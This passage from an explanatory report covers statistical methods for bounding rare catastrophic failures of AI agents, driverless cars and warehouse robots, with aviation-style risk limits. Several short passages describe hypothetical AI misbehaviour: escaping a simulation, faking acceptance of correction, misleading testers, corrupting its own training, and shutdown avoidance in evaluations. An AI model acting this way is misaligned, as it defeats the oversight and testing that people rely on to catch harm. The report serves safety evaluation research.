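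When situations are complex, the share of steps on which the agent asks a question can fall extremely slowly. With F numerical features, the number of questions over T steps grows roughly as T^((2F+1)/(2F+2)). If we ignore constants and logarithms, an agent with one feature asks in about 3 percent of a million steps, and one with ten features asks in about 53 percent. With ten features, the rate would take 10²² steps to fall to 10 percent. The agent must also measure the distance between situations perfectly, which amounts to always knowing when a situation is unfamiliar. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, but suggest that an initial set of recorded data could greatly reduce the number of questions.

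### Letting catastrophes happen in a simulation

An agent can also learn from catastrophic choices if they do no harm. *Online Learning 2*, an Alignment Forum post about an idea from Jessica Taylor, divides learning into two phases. In the first, the learner may choose catastrophic policies because a simulator or a human overseer judges the results. In the second, it deploys a single policy that must almost never cause a catastrophe.

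Simulation removes the harm but not the problem of rarity. If a catastrophe costs L and rewards are at most 1, a standard method needs about

(1 + L)² ln(1/β) / ε²

trials per policy to find one within ε of the best. With L = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.1, this is about 100 trillion, leaving aside constants and the confidence factor.

The post reduces this number by having the learner guess which situations lead to catastrophes and test those more often. The guess can be poor, but it must contain a "grain of truth": every situation must get at least 1/κ of its true share of a policy's catastrophes. The learner corrects for the extra testing by giving each result a lower weight if the situation is rarer in deployment than in the tests. It also caps the penalty for a catastrophe at κ(1 + ε). The cap does no damage because the post assumes that at least one policy is harmless, so the learner only has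 to know that a dangerous policy is worse than that one, not how much worse. The number of trials becomes about

(1 + κ(1 + ε))² ln(1/β) / ε².

With κ = 100, this is about 1.2 million trials per policy, and the cost of a catastrophe no longer matters. According to a comment on the post, the dependence on κ² is almost certainly avoidable.

The method depends on a good guess. If the guess gives no weight to a situation in which a policy fails, the learner never tests the policy there and the guarantee does not apply. *Online Learning 2* acknowledges that it may be very hard to find a suitable guess for every policy, and that the learner must know how often each situation will occur in deployment. A capable system might also escape from its simulation, and its failures would then no longer be harmless.

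A follow-up, *Online Learning 3*, removes the separate training phase, so the learner has to decide as it works when to use a protected exploration step. Both its average loss and the share of steps that need protection fall towards zero, even if an adversary chooses the situations. The learner needs estimates of how often to check for catastrophes. These estimates must never be too low, and in total they can be too high by at most a constant factor.

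## Can rare violations be bounded with less data?

The clean-record rule needs about 3/p episodes because it uses only one fact about each episode, whether it contained a violation. Testers often know more, such as which situations are dangerous and how often they come up, or that a violation requires several unlikely steps in a row. Such knowledge can replace millions of trials, but a bound that relies on it can fail if the knowledge is wrong.

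### Testing dangerous situations more often

Suppose a forklift approaches the warehouse crossing during one delivery in 100, and the robot hits it in one of every ten such cases. The collision rate is then one in 1,000, as before. In an ordinary test, 99 of every 100 deliveries involve no forklift, so they provide no data on how the robot handles one. Importance sampling makes the dangerous situation more common in the test and then corrects the result for that change.

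Let x stand for everything that chance decides in an episode, P(x) for its probability in deployment and q(x) for its probability in the test. Let f(x) be 1 if the episode contains a violation and 0 if it does not. Then

p = Σ P(x) f(x) = Σ q(x) × [P(x)/q(x)] × f(x).

The first sum is the average of f in deployment. The second is the average in the test of f multiplied by a weight, W(x) = P(x)/q(x). The weighted results of n test episodes therefore give an estimate of p that is correct on average:

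estimate of p = (1/n) Σ W(xᵢ) f(xᵢ).

The test must include every situation that can lead to a violation at least occasionally, or the second sum leaves it out.

If the tester has a forklift approach in half of 1,000 test deliveries, the robot has about 50 collisions. Each collision is given a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, the forklift's normal frequency divided by its frequency in the test, so the estimated collision rate is 50 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.001. The standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is about 14 percent of the true rate. An ordinary test would need about 53,000 deliveries to be as precise.

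The reduction in data depends on knowing that a forklift approaches in one delivery in 100. If the true figure is one in 50, the true collision rate is twice the estimate, however many tests are run. The estimate is also sensitive to unexpected kinds of collision. A delivery without an approaching forklift has a weight of 1.98, so a single collision with a parked forklift in the 1,000 tests triples the estimate.

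Weights can be much larger than this when the test seldom includes a situation that is common in deployment, and a few large weights make the estimate unreliable. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, put a cap on them. They draw a share s of the test episodes from a region where they suspect failures, and the rest exactly as in deployment. Every situation is then at least 1 − s times as likely in the test as in deployment, so no weight exceeds 1/(1 − s). They prove that, with confidence 1 − β,

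p ≤ estimate + √(2V ln(2/β)/n) + 7 ln(2/β) / (3(n − 1)(1 − s)),

where V is the sample variance of the weighted results.

One test of the method used a simulated car that has to brake behind another. A simple model that assumed hard braking gave a set of starting conditions from which the car should always stop in time. The simulated car braked more gently, and 0.845 percent of those starts ended in a collision. As the number of runs n grew, the gap between the bound and the true rate shrank roughly as 1/n, compared with 1/√n for ordinary sampling. The gain was smaller for a simulated quadrotor drone, partly because the region where failures were suspected did not include all of them. After a million drone runs, the bound was 1.38 percent with importance sampling and 1.43 percent without it, for a true rate of about 1.37 percent.

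Neither failure was very rare. For very low rates, the last term of the formula limits how small the bound can be. At 95 percent confidence, that term is at least 8.6/n even if no run fails, whereas n ordinary episodes without a violation give a bound of about 3/n. The capped method therefore gives a more precise estimate of a failure rate that is high enough to observe, but it does not reduce the number of trials needed to prove that a rate is below a very low limit.

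### Driverless cars in hostile traffic

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, used importance sampling to cut the very large mileage needed to test driverless cars. They built a traffic simulation from recordings of real driving, then used reinforcement learning to train the surrounding cars to make dangerous moves, such as cutting in, at selected moments. They weighted each crash by the probability of the surrounding cars' moves in normal traffic divided by their probability in the hostile traffic.

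Feng and colleagues needed 190 million episodes in normal traffic, but only about 91,000 in hostile traffic, to estimate the crash rate on a two-lane highway to within 30 percent. Each episode covered 400 metres. This was a reduction of about 2,100 times, not counting the training of the hostile cars. For trips of 25 kilometres, the reduction was about 940 times. They also ran more than 200 million episodes of normal traffic to check the answer. The car crashed in about one normal episode in 6 million and one hostile episode in 300, but after weighting, the two rates agreed within the precision of the tests.

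They also drove a real car on two closed tracks while its software reacted to simulated traffic. The estimates reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. Testing with normal traffic would have required more than 20 million tests on each.

The weights correct for the hostility of the traffic, but not for mistakes in the simulation of normal traffic, which are hard to rule out. In a follow-up from the same group, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared crashes among simulated human drivers with records from Michigan and found nearly identical rates, 2.93 and 3.00 per million miles. However, they had adjusted how often the simulated drivers make mistakes to match real crash statistics, as they explain in *Part I* (2026). The agreement mainly confirms that the adjustment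 worked, and it provides little evidence about how people would react to a driverless car. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) lists unrealistic behaviour and an unrealistic mix of situations among the weaknesses of existing simulations of dangerous traffic.

The follow-up tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, and estimated one crash per 330 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers. At that rate, about 10,000 simulated miles of normal traffic would have produced 30 crashes, enough to estimate the rate to within about 30 percent, so importance sampling was hardly necessary. It is much more useful for a car that crashes as rarely as a human driver.

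### Proving that most situations are safe

If the warehouse can prove that the robot hits things only when a forklift approaches, the tester only has to examine deliveries in which one does. If that happens in 1 of every 100 deliveries, a limit of one collision in 1,000 deliveries allows a collision in one in ten of these. The tester can then show with 95 percent confidence that the robot meets the limit by running 29 such deliveries without a collision. Without the proof, the tester would need 2,995 ordinary deliveries without a collision.

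In general, suppose a proof covers everything except a region with probability w, and the violation rate inside that region is p_R. The overall rate is then

p = w × p_R,

so p is at most δ if p_R is at most δ/w. By the clean-record rule, showing this takes about 3w/δ trials inside the region, which reduces the usual number by a factor of 1/w. Ray and Thakkar work out what this means for software that may fail at most once in a billion runs.

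| Probability of the region without a proof | Clean runs needed inside it |
|---|---|
| 1 (no proof at all) | 3 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 1 in a million | 3,000 |
| 1 in a billion or less | none |

The proof comes from a solver, a program that checks whole ranges of inputs at once. In one of Ray and Thakkar's examples, a single call to the solver proves that a monitoring program can go wrong only for inputs of 50 or more, which have a total probability of 0.0057. The tester then samples only those inputs, each of which is about 176 times as informative as a random input.

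The figures in the table are calculated, and their experimental results were more mixed. They ran their tool, DiSE, on 126 benchmark programs, with up to 2,000 runs each. It proved the exact failure rate for 59 of them, which sampling alone can never do. But it beat plain sampling on only 64 programs and lost on the other 62. Its median margin of error was 0.003, compared with 0.0005 for plain sampling.

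The programs were deterministic and had whole-number inputs. A neural network that steers by camera is much harder to analyse. The calculation also requires the tester to know exactly how often each input occurs. If a forklift approaches in one delivery in 20 instead of one in 100, the same 29 trials support only a weaker limit of one collision in 200 deliveries. The clean trials do not provide the proof or the value of w, just as they do not provide the smallest transition probability.

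### Splitting a rare event into stages

Some violations require an agent to succeed at several steps. To test whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task, such as setting up its own infrastructure, developers divide the task into milestones, place the agent in a prepared state at the start of each one, and let it try several times. An agent with a one in ten chance at each of four milestones completes all four on average once in 10,000 tries, but a tester can estimate the chance at each milestone with a few dozen trials.

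In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate what can be concluded from such a test if the agent fails every time. Their example uses published results in which two Gemini 1.0 models each failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones. At 97.5 percent confidence, each model's 40 failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 8.8 percent at every milestone. The chance of four successes in a row is then at most 0.088⁴, or about one in 16,600. Establishing the same bound with complete runs of the task would take about 61,000 runs, all of them failures.

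A deployed agent can try again after a failure, so the risk depends on how much progress each failure erases. Suppose the chance of ever completing the task must be at most 1 percent, and let B be the total number of attempts at individual milestones.

Under full reset, every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, so it needs four successes in a row. Such a series can start at B − 3 different points, so its probability is at most

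(B − 3) × 0.088⁴.

The chance of four successes in a row stays below 1 percent for up to 169 attempts. A computer-assisted proof extends the limit to 185. If the agent instead keeps all its progress, it needs any four successes, even with failures between them. With a success rate of 8.8 percent, the chance of at least four successes is 0.8 percent in ten attempts and 1.2 percent in eleven. The same 40 failures therefore justify only ten attempts under the 1 percent threshold.

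While success remains rare, the risk is roughly proportional to the number of attempts, B, under full reset and to B⁴ if the agent keeps its progress. For a risk limit of one in 10,000 over a million attempts, the test needs about 1,200 failures in the first case and 16 million in the second.

These numbers depend on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption, which is that the agent's chance of passing the next milestone is no higher in deployment than in the staged test, whatever has happened earlier in the deployment. The staged test does not check this assumption. Suppose that in 1 percent of deployments the agent finds a tool that lets it pass every milestone, and that it otherwise always fails. If there are two milestones, a fresh attempt at either succeeds 1 percent of the time, and multiplying the two rates gives one in 10,000. The true chance of passing both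 is one in 100, because an agent that passes the first has the tool and will also pass the second. Butler and Finelli raised a similar objection to redundant programs, since the probabilities of failures with a common cause cannot simply be multiplied.

The model also does not allow for agents that bypass a milestone or improve with practice. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier research in which milestone-based estimates were lower than the success rate on the whole task.

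### Forecasting from near misses

A pass-or-fail test ignores how close each episode came to a violation. That closeness is easy to measure in language models. They generate words partly at random, so the same prompt may produce a refusal nearly every time and a harmful answer once in a million. A developer can calculate the probability of a specific answer directly from the model, without waiting for it to appear.

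Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to predict risks in deployments much larger than the test. Let r(n) be the probability of a harmful answer that only one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. The fitted law is

−ln r(n) = K × n^(−c),

where K and c are positive constants. Plotted against ln n, the quantity −ln(−ln r) forms a straight line, which Jones and colleagues fit to the ten highest values in the test and then extend. The law comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. The theory allows three forms for the tail of a distribution, and they assume the one named after Gumbel.

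Suppose r is one in a million for the top prompt in 100 and one in 10,000 for the top prompt in 1,000. Then −ln r falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. The law predicts that it falls by another third with each further factor of ten, which gives a risk of about 0.2 percent for the top prompt in 10,000 and 1.7 percent for the top prompt in 100,000. Under the law, r(n) approaches 1 as n grows, so the predicted risk can never be zero. The law can be used to forecast how soon a failure becomes likely, but only on the assumption that one is possible.

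Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts.

| Measure | Gumbel forecast | Bell curve fitted to all the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the highest probability | factor of about 50 | factor of about 250 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
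| Average error in the chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 prompts | factor of about 20 | factor of about 300 |

Individual errors varied widely around the averages. About 72 percent of the Gumbel forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the true value, and the rest were further off. Results were better on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, where the average error was five percentage points.

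In most of the experiments on dangerous substances, only one specific sentence counted as a harmful answer. Real instructions can take many forms, so measuring their total probability requires sampling many answers to each prompt. In a smaller experiment that did this, 75 percent of the forecasts were right about when at least one prompt would produce harmful answers more than half the time.

Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a fit to ten values depends heavily on which prompts are in the test, and that a small test may not reach the part of the tail where the law holds. They checked deployments at most about 1,000 times larger than the test, whereas popular models answer billions of prompts. They also assume that deployment prompts resemble the test prompts, although attackers adapt. The forecasts have no stated confidence level, so a developer can use them as a warning of a coming problem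 but not to establish that a violation rate is below δ.

### Keeping evidence after the policy changes

Retraining a policy normally means testing it again from the beginning, a problem that also affects Waymo's pooled mileage. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, derive a bound that carries over from an old policy to a new one if the two are similar enough. Suppose the new policy never chooses an action with more than M times the probability that the old policy gives it. The probability of a complete run is the product of its action probabilities and its transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same for both policies, so over H steps no run is more than M^H times as likely under the new policy. Adding up all the runs that contain a violation gives

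p_new ≤ M^H × p_old.

This bound needs no trials of the new policy. During and after training, the method replaces any choice that would violate the ratio limit with the closest one that satisfies it. The old policy must choose actions partly at random, because the new policy can't use any action that the old policy never takes.

The bound quickly becomes useless as M or H grows. Cloete and colleagues tested it on a simulated robot that has to reach a goal within 21 steps without entering a hazard. About 10,000 runs showed that the old policy fails at most 0.9 percent of the time. With M = 1.12, the bound for the new policy is about 10 percent, and with M = 1.25 it is nearly 100 percent. Over that whole range, 1,000 test runs of each new policy gave a bound of about 2.5 percent. Performance also improved little, with the robot reaching the goal only 2 percent faster at M = 1.12.

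For an episode of 1,000 steps, even M = 1.005 would raise a 0.9 percent bound to more than 100 percent. An operator who can accept the risk of testing the new policy, including any violations during the test, will therefore usually get a much tighter bound by testing it. The ratio bound is useful when even the first run of the new policy has to be safe. If p_old is exactly zero, p_new is also zero for any M.

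### Searching for failures

Testers can also use an optimiser to search for violations directly. A single violation proves that the policy fails the worst-case criterion, and it gives engineers a specific fault to fix. A good agent fails too rarely for the search to learn from its failures, so in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato and colleagues trained a model to predict failures using weaker versions of the agent, which fail more often. They then used the model to choose difficult situations for testing the finished agent, and found failures far faster than random testing did.

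Feng and colleagues faced the same problem in 2023 when they trained the eight cars nearest to a simulated driverless car to make it crash. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress, because almost all its training data came from moments when no crash was possible. They removed these moments, 99.3 percent of all steps, and trained again with the same algorithm. The surrounding cars then learned to cause crashes, in one case by boxing the driverless car in from three sides. A tester who had stopped after the first search would have missed these weaknesses, so a search that finds no failures may mean only that the search was poor, not that the policy is safe.

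Even a successful search does not show how often the policy fails. Jones and colleagues point out that an optimiser can find failures too rare to occur in practice, and can miss others because it explores the wrong kind of input or settles on a poor solution. To estimate the failure rate, the tester has to know how likely each dangerous situation is in deployment and weight the results accordingly, as in importance sampling.

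In the Autoware study, Liu and colleagues used hostile traffic to estimate the crash rate and also discovered that the car stopped unexpectedly in certain roundabouts. The developers fixed the fault after hearing about it. The estimate of one crash per 330 miles applies to the version tested, so the repaired version needs a new estimate.

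## Which criterion suits which kind of harm?

A limit on average cost suits harm that is frequent, repairable and easy to price, such as scraped racking. Injuries and deaths need a limit on their probability, and the limit should be lower for worse harm. The worst-case criterion is practical mainly where a designer can physically remove the danger, for example with a locked gate. One warehouse robot can cause all these kinds of harm, so its owner may need several criteria.

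### What decides the choice

Under a limit on average harm, episodes with little harm offset episodes with a lot. This is reasonable only if the system and the people around it recover from the more harmful episodes. Conventional reinforcement learning algorithms assume that an agent can eventually get from any state to any other. Wachi and colleagues point out that this assumption often fails in practice, because an agent can't recover on its own after a catastrophic action. They cite a 2012 algorithm by Moldovan and Abbeel that requires the agent to be able to return to its safe starting state. This requirement stops a robot from driving down a staircase it can't climb back up, but it doesn't prevent every irreparable harm, since a robot that has injured a driver can still return to its charging station.

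Expected cost also assumes that harms add up. A thousand scrapes cost a thousand times as much as one if each needs a separate repair. But if the racking collapses after the hundredth scrape in the same place, that scrape is far worse than the first. The designer then has to include the racking's condition in the state, or limit the probability of reaching a hundred scrapes in one place.

More episodes make the average a better guide to what the owner will pay, but they also make a rare violation more likely. If a fleet makes 10,000 deliveries a day, it will have between 29,800 and 30,200 scrapes in the aisle on about 95 percent of days. The same fleet can expect about ten collisions a day on the crossing. For a machine that runs only once, such as a space probe, an average over imaginary repetitions is a poor guide to what will happen.

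If every available action carries some risk, none meets the worst-case criterion, and the designer has to compare probabilities or average costs instead. The worst-case criterion also requires some prior knowledge of which outcomes are possible, since data alone can't establish this.

### Arguments for and against each criterion

The main argument for expected cost is that it permits trade-offs. A warehouse operator can accept more scrapes in exchange for fewer dropped parcels if they know what each costs.

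One objection is that these trade-offs are only as good as the costs assigned to each harm, and catastrophes are the hardest harms to assign a cost to. If a collision is assigned a cost of 1,000, the crossing has an expected cost of 1 per delivery, which is within a limit of 5. It exceeds that limit once the collision's assigned cost is above 5,000. If the collision could kill the driver, two reasonable people might disagree about its cost by far more than a factor of five. Data from more deliveries would help them estimate how often collisions happen, but wouldn't help them agree on the cost of a death.

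A chance constraint avoids this problem because it needs only a definition of a violation, not a numerical weight for each harm. Designers can also test it directly with the clean-record rule. However, it counts a bruise and a death the same if both are violations, and the permitted probability δ has to shrink as the number of episodes grows, because small risks add up. Designers can address both weaknesses by setting a separate δ for each degree of harm, based on the total number of episodes.

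CVaR takes severity into account without letting the many harmless episodes dilute the worst ones. However, the result depends on α, and nothing in the mathematics says which α is right. CVaR also needs prices. If a harm of cost L has a probability p below α and nothing else costs anything, then

CVaR_α = pL/α.

For a single harm with probability below α, CVaR equals the expected cost multiplied by 1/α. At α = 0.01, a harm assigned a cost of 1,000 has the same effect as one assigned 100,000 under a limit on expected cost. CVaR is therefore more cautious, but if the owner has set the cost of a death 10,000 times too low, the limit is still far too lenient. CVaR is best for large losses that the owner can afford, such as damaged stock, when the owner knows their costs and worries about a very bad day.

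The worst-case criterion matches what most people want for irreparable harm, and it doesn't weaken as episodes accumulate, but it can be impossible to satisfy. *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, a post on an AI safety forum, gives an example. If an agent learns what people want from its observations, some sequence of observations would presumably convince it that everyone was better off dead. Cosmic rays can flip bits in a computer's memory, so they have a tiny but positive probability of creating that sequence. This means no such agent is safe for its whole lifetime with probability 1.

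The post treats that risk as acceptable and uses the example to ask what designers should try to prove instead. One reply proposes a bound under which the agent is nearly optimal by a given time, except with a small probability. This bound replaces the worst-case criterion with a high-probability one.

Designers can restore the worst-case guarantee by leaving cosmic rays out of the model, but then the guarantee depends on what else they have left out. Suppose they prove that collisions are impossible in a warehouse by assuming that a gate always keeps forklifts out of the aisle. If someone leaves the gate open during one delivery in 10,000, and a forklift hits the robot in one in ten of those deliveries, the fleet has about 36 collisions a year, even though the proof is correct under its assumption.

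### How aviation ties probability to severity

Civil aviation combines several of these criteria. In the United States, regulation 25.1309 covers the systems of large aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *System Safety Assessments* (2024) revised it, effective that September, to bring it as close as possible to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA)'s requirements. The accompanying guidance, FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), sorts failure conditions by their effects and gives each class its own probability limit.

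| Class | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | inconvenience to passengers | no limit |
| Minor | slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | about 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | about 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | serious or fatal injury to a small number of people other than the flight crew | about 10⁻⁷ or less |
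| Catastrophic | two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ or less |

Each class of failure, from minor to catastrophic, has to be about a hundred times rarer than the one before. The ratios would be the same if each class had a hundred times the cost of the previous one and were allowed to contribute equally to the average cost. But under separate limits, an aircraft can't offset a higher rate of catastrophic failures by having very few minor ones.

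The figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour comes from British work on Concorde in the 1960s. The British regulator put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a combined limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all catastrophic system failures. Checking the combined total was impractical, so the regulator assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit, 10⁻⁹ per hour.

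A designer of a learned policy can derive δ in the same way, by starting from a tolerable total and dividing it among the ways the harm can happen. The division matters because the risks add up. Suppose 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, or 90 million hours in all. At 10⁻⁹ per hour, any one catastrophic condition has about a 9 percent chance of occurring in that time. A hundred such conditions, all at the limit, would cause about nine accidents on average. The FAA says its figures are not accident-rate goals, and keeps them because the resulting level of safety has proved acceptable in service.

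Test flights alone can't demonstrate a rate as low as 10⁻⁹, so manufacturers show compliance mainly through safety analysis. Where necessary, they use ground, flight or simulator tests to confirm what a failure would do. In a fault tree, for example, an engineer works back from an accident to the combinations of component failures that could cause it, then calculates the accident's probability from the components' failure rates.

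The regulation also contains a worst-case rule. Designers must assume that any single component can fail during a flight, however unlikely, and the failure must not be catastrophic. Several failures with a common cause count as one. Designers use probabilities mainly to assess combinations of independent failures. The FAA makes narrow exceptions, such as when it agrees that a failure is so physically implausible that nobody should expect it ever to happen. If designers applied this rule to a robot, they would assume that the learned policy can choose the worst possible action at any moment, and add a separate safeguard to prevent a death when it does.

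A backup can fail without anyone noticing, so the 2024 revision adds limits for catastrophes caused by two failures, one of which may have gone undetected for more than one flight. The probability that the hidden failure is already present should be at most 1 in 1,000, and the second failure, which would complete the accident, should have a rate of about 10⁻⁵ per hour or less. Together these limits would allow a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, so the stricter overall limit of 10⁻⁹ still applies.

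The guidance also restricts averaging. If a failure matters only during certain phases of flight, such as landing, the manufacturer has to meet the limit during those phases, rather than on average over the whole flight. By the same reasoning, if a robot is dangerous only during shift changes, the owner should apply the limit to deliveries made then.

The FAA doesn't rely on calculated failure rates alone. A rate below 10⁻⁹ is insufficient if experience shows the failure can happen. For emergency evacuation equipment, the FAA could not work out meaningful probabilities because evacuations vary too much, so it requires specific design features or reliability demonstrations. For systems too complex to test exhaustively, it accepts a disciplined development process that looks for errors in the requirements, the design and the finished product. This process is harder to apply to a neural network,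 whose behaviour comes from training rather than a written design that engineers can check part by part.

### Low stakes and high stakes

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what their designers intend, make a similar distinction. In *Low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. Only the system's average behaviour then matters, over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. The system may behave badly on unfamiliar inputs, but retraining corrects it before the damage becomes serious.

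Christiano states the goal as a limit on how much value is lost in comparison with a well-aligned system. Over T decisions, the loss should be at most on the order of

ρk√T.

Here ρ is the largest difference that a single decision can make, and k is the number of decisions the system makes before it can learn from new data. The most damage the system can do before retraining is therefore ρk. If the warehouse retrains its robots every night, k is 10,000 deliveries. If each delivery can do at most 10 units of damage, ρk is 100,000. If a delivery can kill someone, ρk is unacceptable even when k is 1.

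The total loss grows only with √T, so the average loss per decision falls towards zero. Standard theory proves such a bound for convex problems, in which training can't get stuck on a poor solution. Training a neural network isn't a convex problem, and Christiano gives only an informal argument that it should behave similarly.

Whether the stakes are low depends on both the system and its surroundings. A speed limiter lowers ρ, and faster retraining lowers k. Christiano's definition also requires that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people, since either would prevent correction.

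Low-stakes decisions can still add up to a disaster. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change must happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. Even then, if people can't understand what an AI system is doing, things can get steadily worse without any single decision looking alarming. Continued correction therefore works only if the people who score the decisions can recognise harm. In a later review of Christiano's post, a reader argues that existing techniques have largely solved the low-stakes problem, but cites no specific evidence.

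Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* (2019, first published in 2016) addresses high-stakes harm. It defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people are unwilling to let it happen even once, such as a self-driving car speeding up to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. Christiano evaluates a learning algorithm by two separate numbers, the probability of a catastrophe and the total reward if none occurs, so no amount of reward can compensate for a catastrophe.

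Christiano assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that this is a strong assumption. If the environment can do anything and only the outcome counts, some environment will produce a catastrophe regardless of what the agent does. The designer therefore has to either limit what the environment can do or define a catastrophe as a bad decision by the agent. Christiano leans towards the second option in his post, since he counts an event only if the agent chose catastrophically badly in a plausible situation. Under that definition, an agent can meet the criterion even if people die in accidents it could not have foreseen.

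Shah also doubted that designers need to train against catastrophes explicitly, since even a fairly weak agent that accepts human correction should know enough to avoid them. Wei Dai answered that without such training, an agent might only appear to accept correction in the situations it was trained on, and then do something harmful after deployment. Shah agreed that this made a stronger case for explicit training.

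Joe Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), calls the central difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers have to train and test an AI system where failure is harmless, then rely on it where failure could mean losing control of it. They can't test it directly in the dangerous situations, and they may not get a second attempt.

Carlsmith also gives reasons not to treat this as hopeless. People trust close friends not to kill them, though they have never tested this, and engineers landed on the Moon at the first attempt. An AI system also has to behave safely only in the dangerous situations it actually meets, not in every imaginable one. But an AI system may be actively trying to mislead its testers, so its good behaviour in testing is weaker evidence than the same record from Moon-landing equipment, which has no such motive.

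The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* defines catastrophic behaviour as behaviour that must never occur, but aims to estimate its probability. Even billions of sampled inputs may not include a failure, so the paper proposes estimating the probability from the network's internal structure. Suppose a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active 1 percent of the time. If the features are independent, the probability is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, but if they tend to occur together, it could be far higher. In the paper's experiments, this approach had not yet done better than importance sampling.

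### A worked choice for the warehouse

Suppose a company has 50 robots that each make 200 deliveries a day, for a total of 10,000 a day or 3.65 million a year. The company wants to limit both scrapes and injuries.

Scrapes are frequent and repairable, and their costs add up, so the company limits the average cost per delivery. With a yearly repair allowance of 14.6 million, the budget is d = 4 per delivery. A contact sensor stops the robot after its tenth scrape, which keeps the cost of a delivery between 0 and 10. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 deliveries are enough to estimate the mean to within 0.5 at 95 percent confidence. Deliveries through the aisle have an average cost of about 3, so the company can conclude that the true mean is at most about 3.5, which is within the budget. The fleet makes 738 deliveries in under two hours, but the company should sample them over several days and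 shifts so that they reflect normal conditions.

Some scrapes are unavoidable in the aisle, and the average limit allows for them. If the company also wants no more than one delivery in 100 to have more than five scrapes, it needs 299 deliveries in a row with five or fewer.

For injuries, the company uses a chance constraint. It decides how many years should pass on average between injuries of each kind, and calls this number Y. With N deliveries a year, the permitted probability per delivery is

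δ = 1/(N × Y).

| Harm | Tolerance for the whole fleet | δ per delivery | Clean deliveries, 95% confidence | Time at 10,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury that needs first aid | 1 a year | 1 in 3.65 million | 10.9 million | 3 years |
| Serious injury | 1 in 100 years | 1 in 365 million | 1.09 billion | 300 years |
| Death | 1 in 10,000 years | 1 in 36.5 billion | 109 billion | 30,000 years |

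The time required is about three times Y, whatever the size of the fleet. Twice as many robots would complete twice as many deliveries in the same time, but δ would be half as large, so the company would need twice as many clean deliveries.

Rejecting a bad route is much quicker. On the crossing, the fleet would have its first collision after an average of about 1,000 deliveries, or two and a half hours. If one collision in 100 seriously injures a driver, the crossing causes about 36 serious injuries a year, over 3,600 times the tolerance. The route would still meet the average-cost limit of 4 if each collision were assigned a cost of 1,000.

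The aisle may be safe enough, but the company can't wait 300 years to find out. As an aircraft manufacturer would, it can divide the accident into parts. Suppose a person steps into the robot's path in one delivery out of 100. The company adds an emergency brake that doesn't depend on the learned policy, so a serious injury requires both the policy and the brake to fail. The limit of 1 in 365 million is met if

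- the policy fails to stop in at most 1 of every 1,000 encounters
- the brake fails in at most 1 of every 3,650 emergencies.

If the company tests with a dummy in place of a person, it can show the policy's part with 2,995 clean encounters and the brake's part with about 10,900 clean stops. At one trial a minute, the two sets of tests together take about ten days. Each conclusion has 95 percent confidence, so both hold together with at least 90 percent confidence.

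The company needs fewer tests because it assumes that the two failures are independent. If a wet floor makes both the policy and the brake fail in one encounter in a million, the rate of serious injury is nearly four times the limit, and 14,000 tests on a dry floor would not reveal it. The company also has to check the brake regularly, because a hidden fault could leave the policy as the only protection.

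For deaths, the company can apply the worst-case criterion to the machine instead of the policy. A robot too light and slow to kill anyone on contact meets the criterion whatever the policy does, even after retraining. Engineers can show this from the robot's mechanics, without counting deliveries. Their analysis covers only the dangers they have considered, so they also have to check whether the robot could knock over the racking or drop its load on someone.
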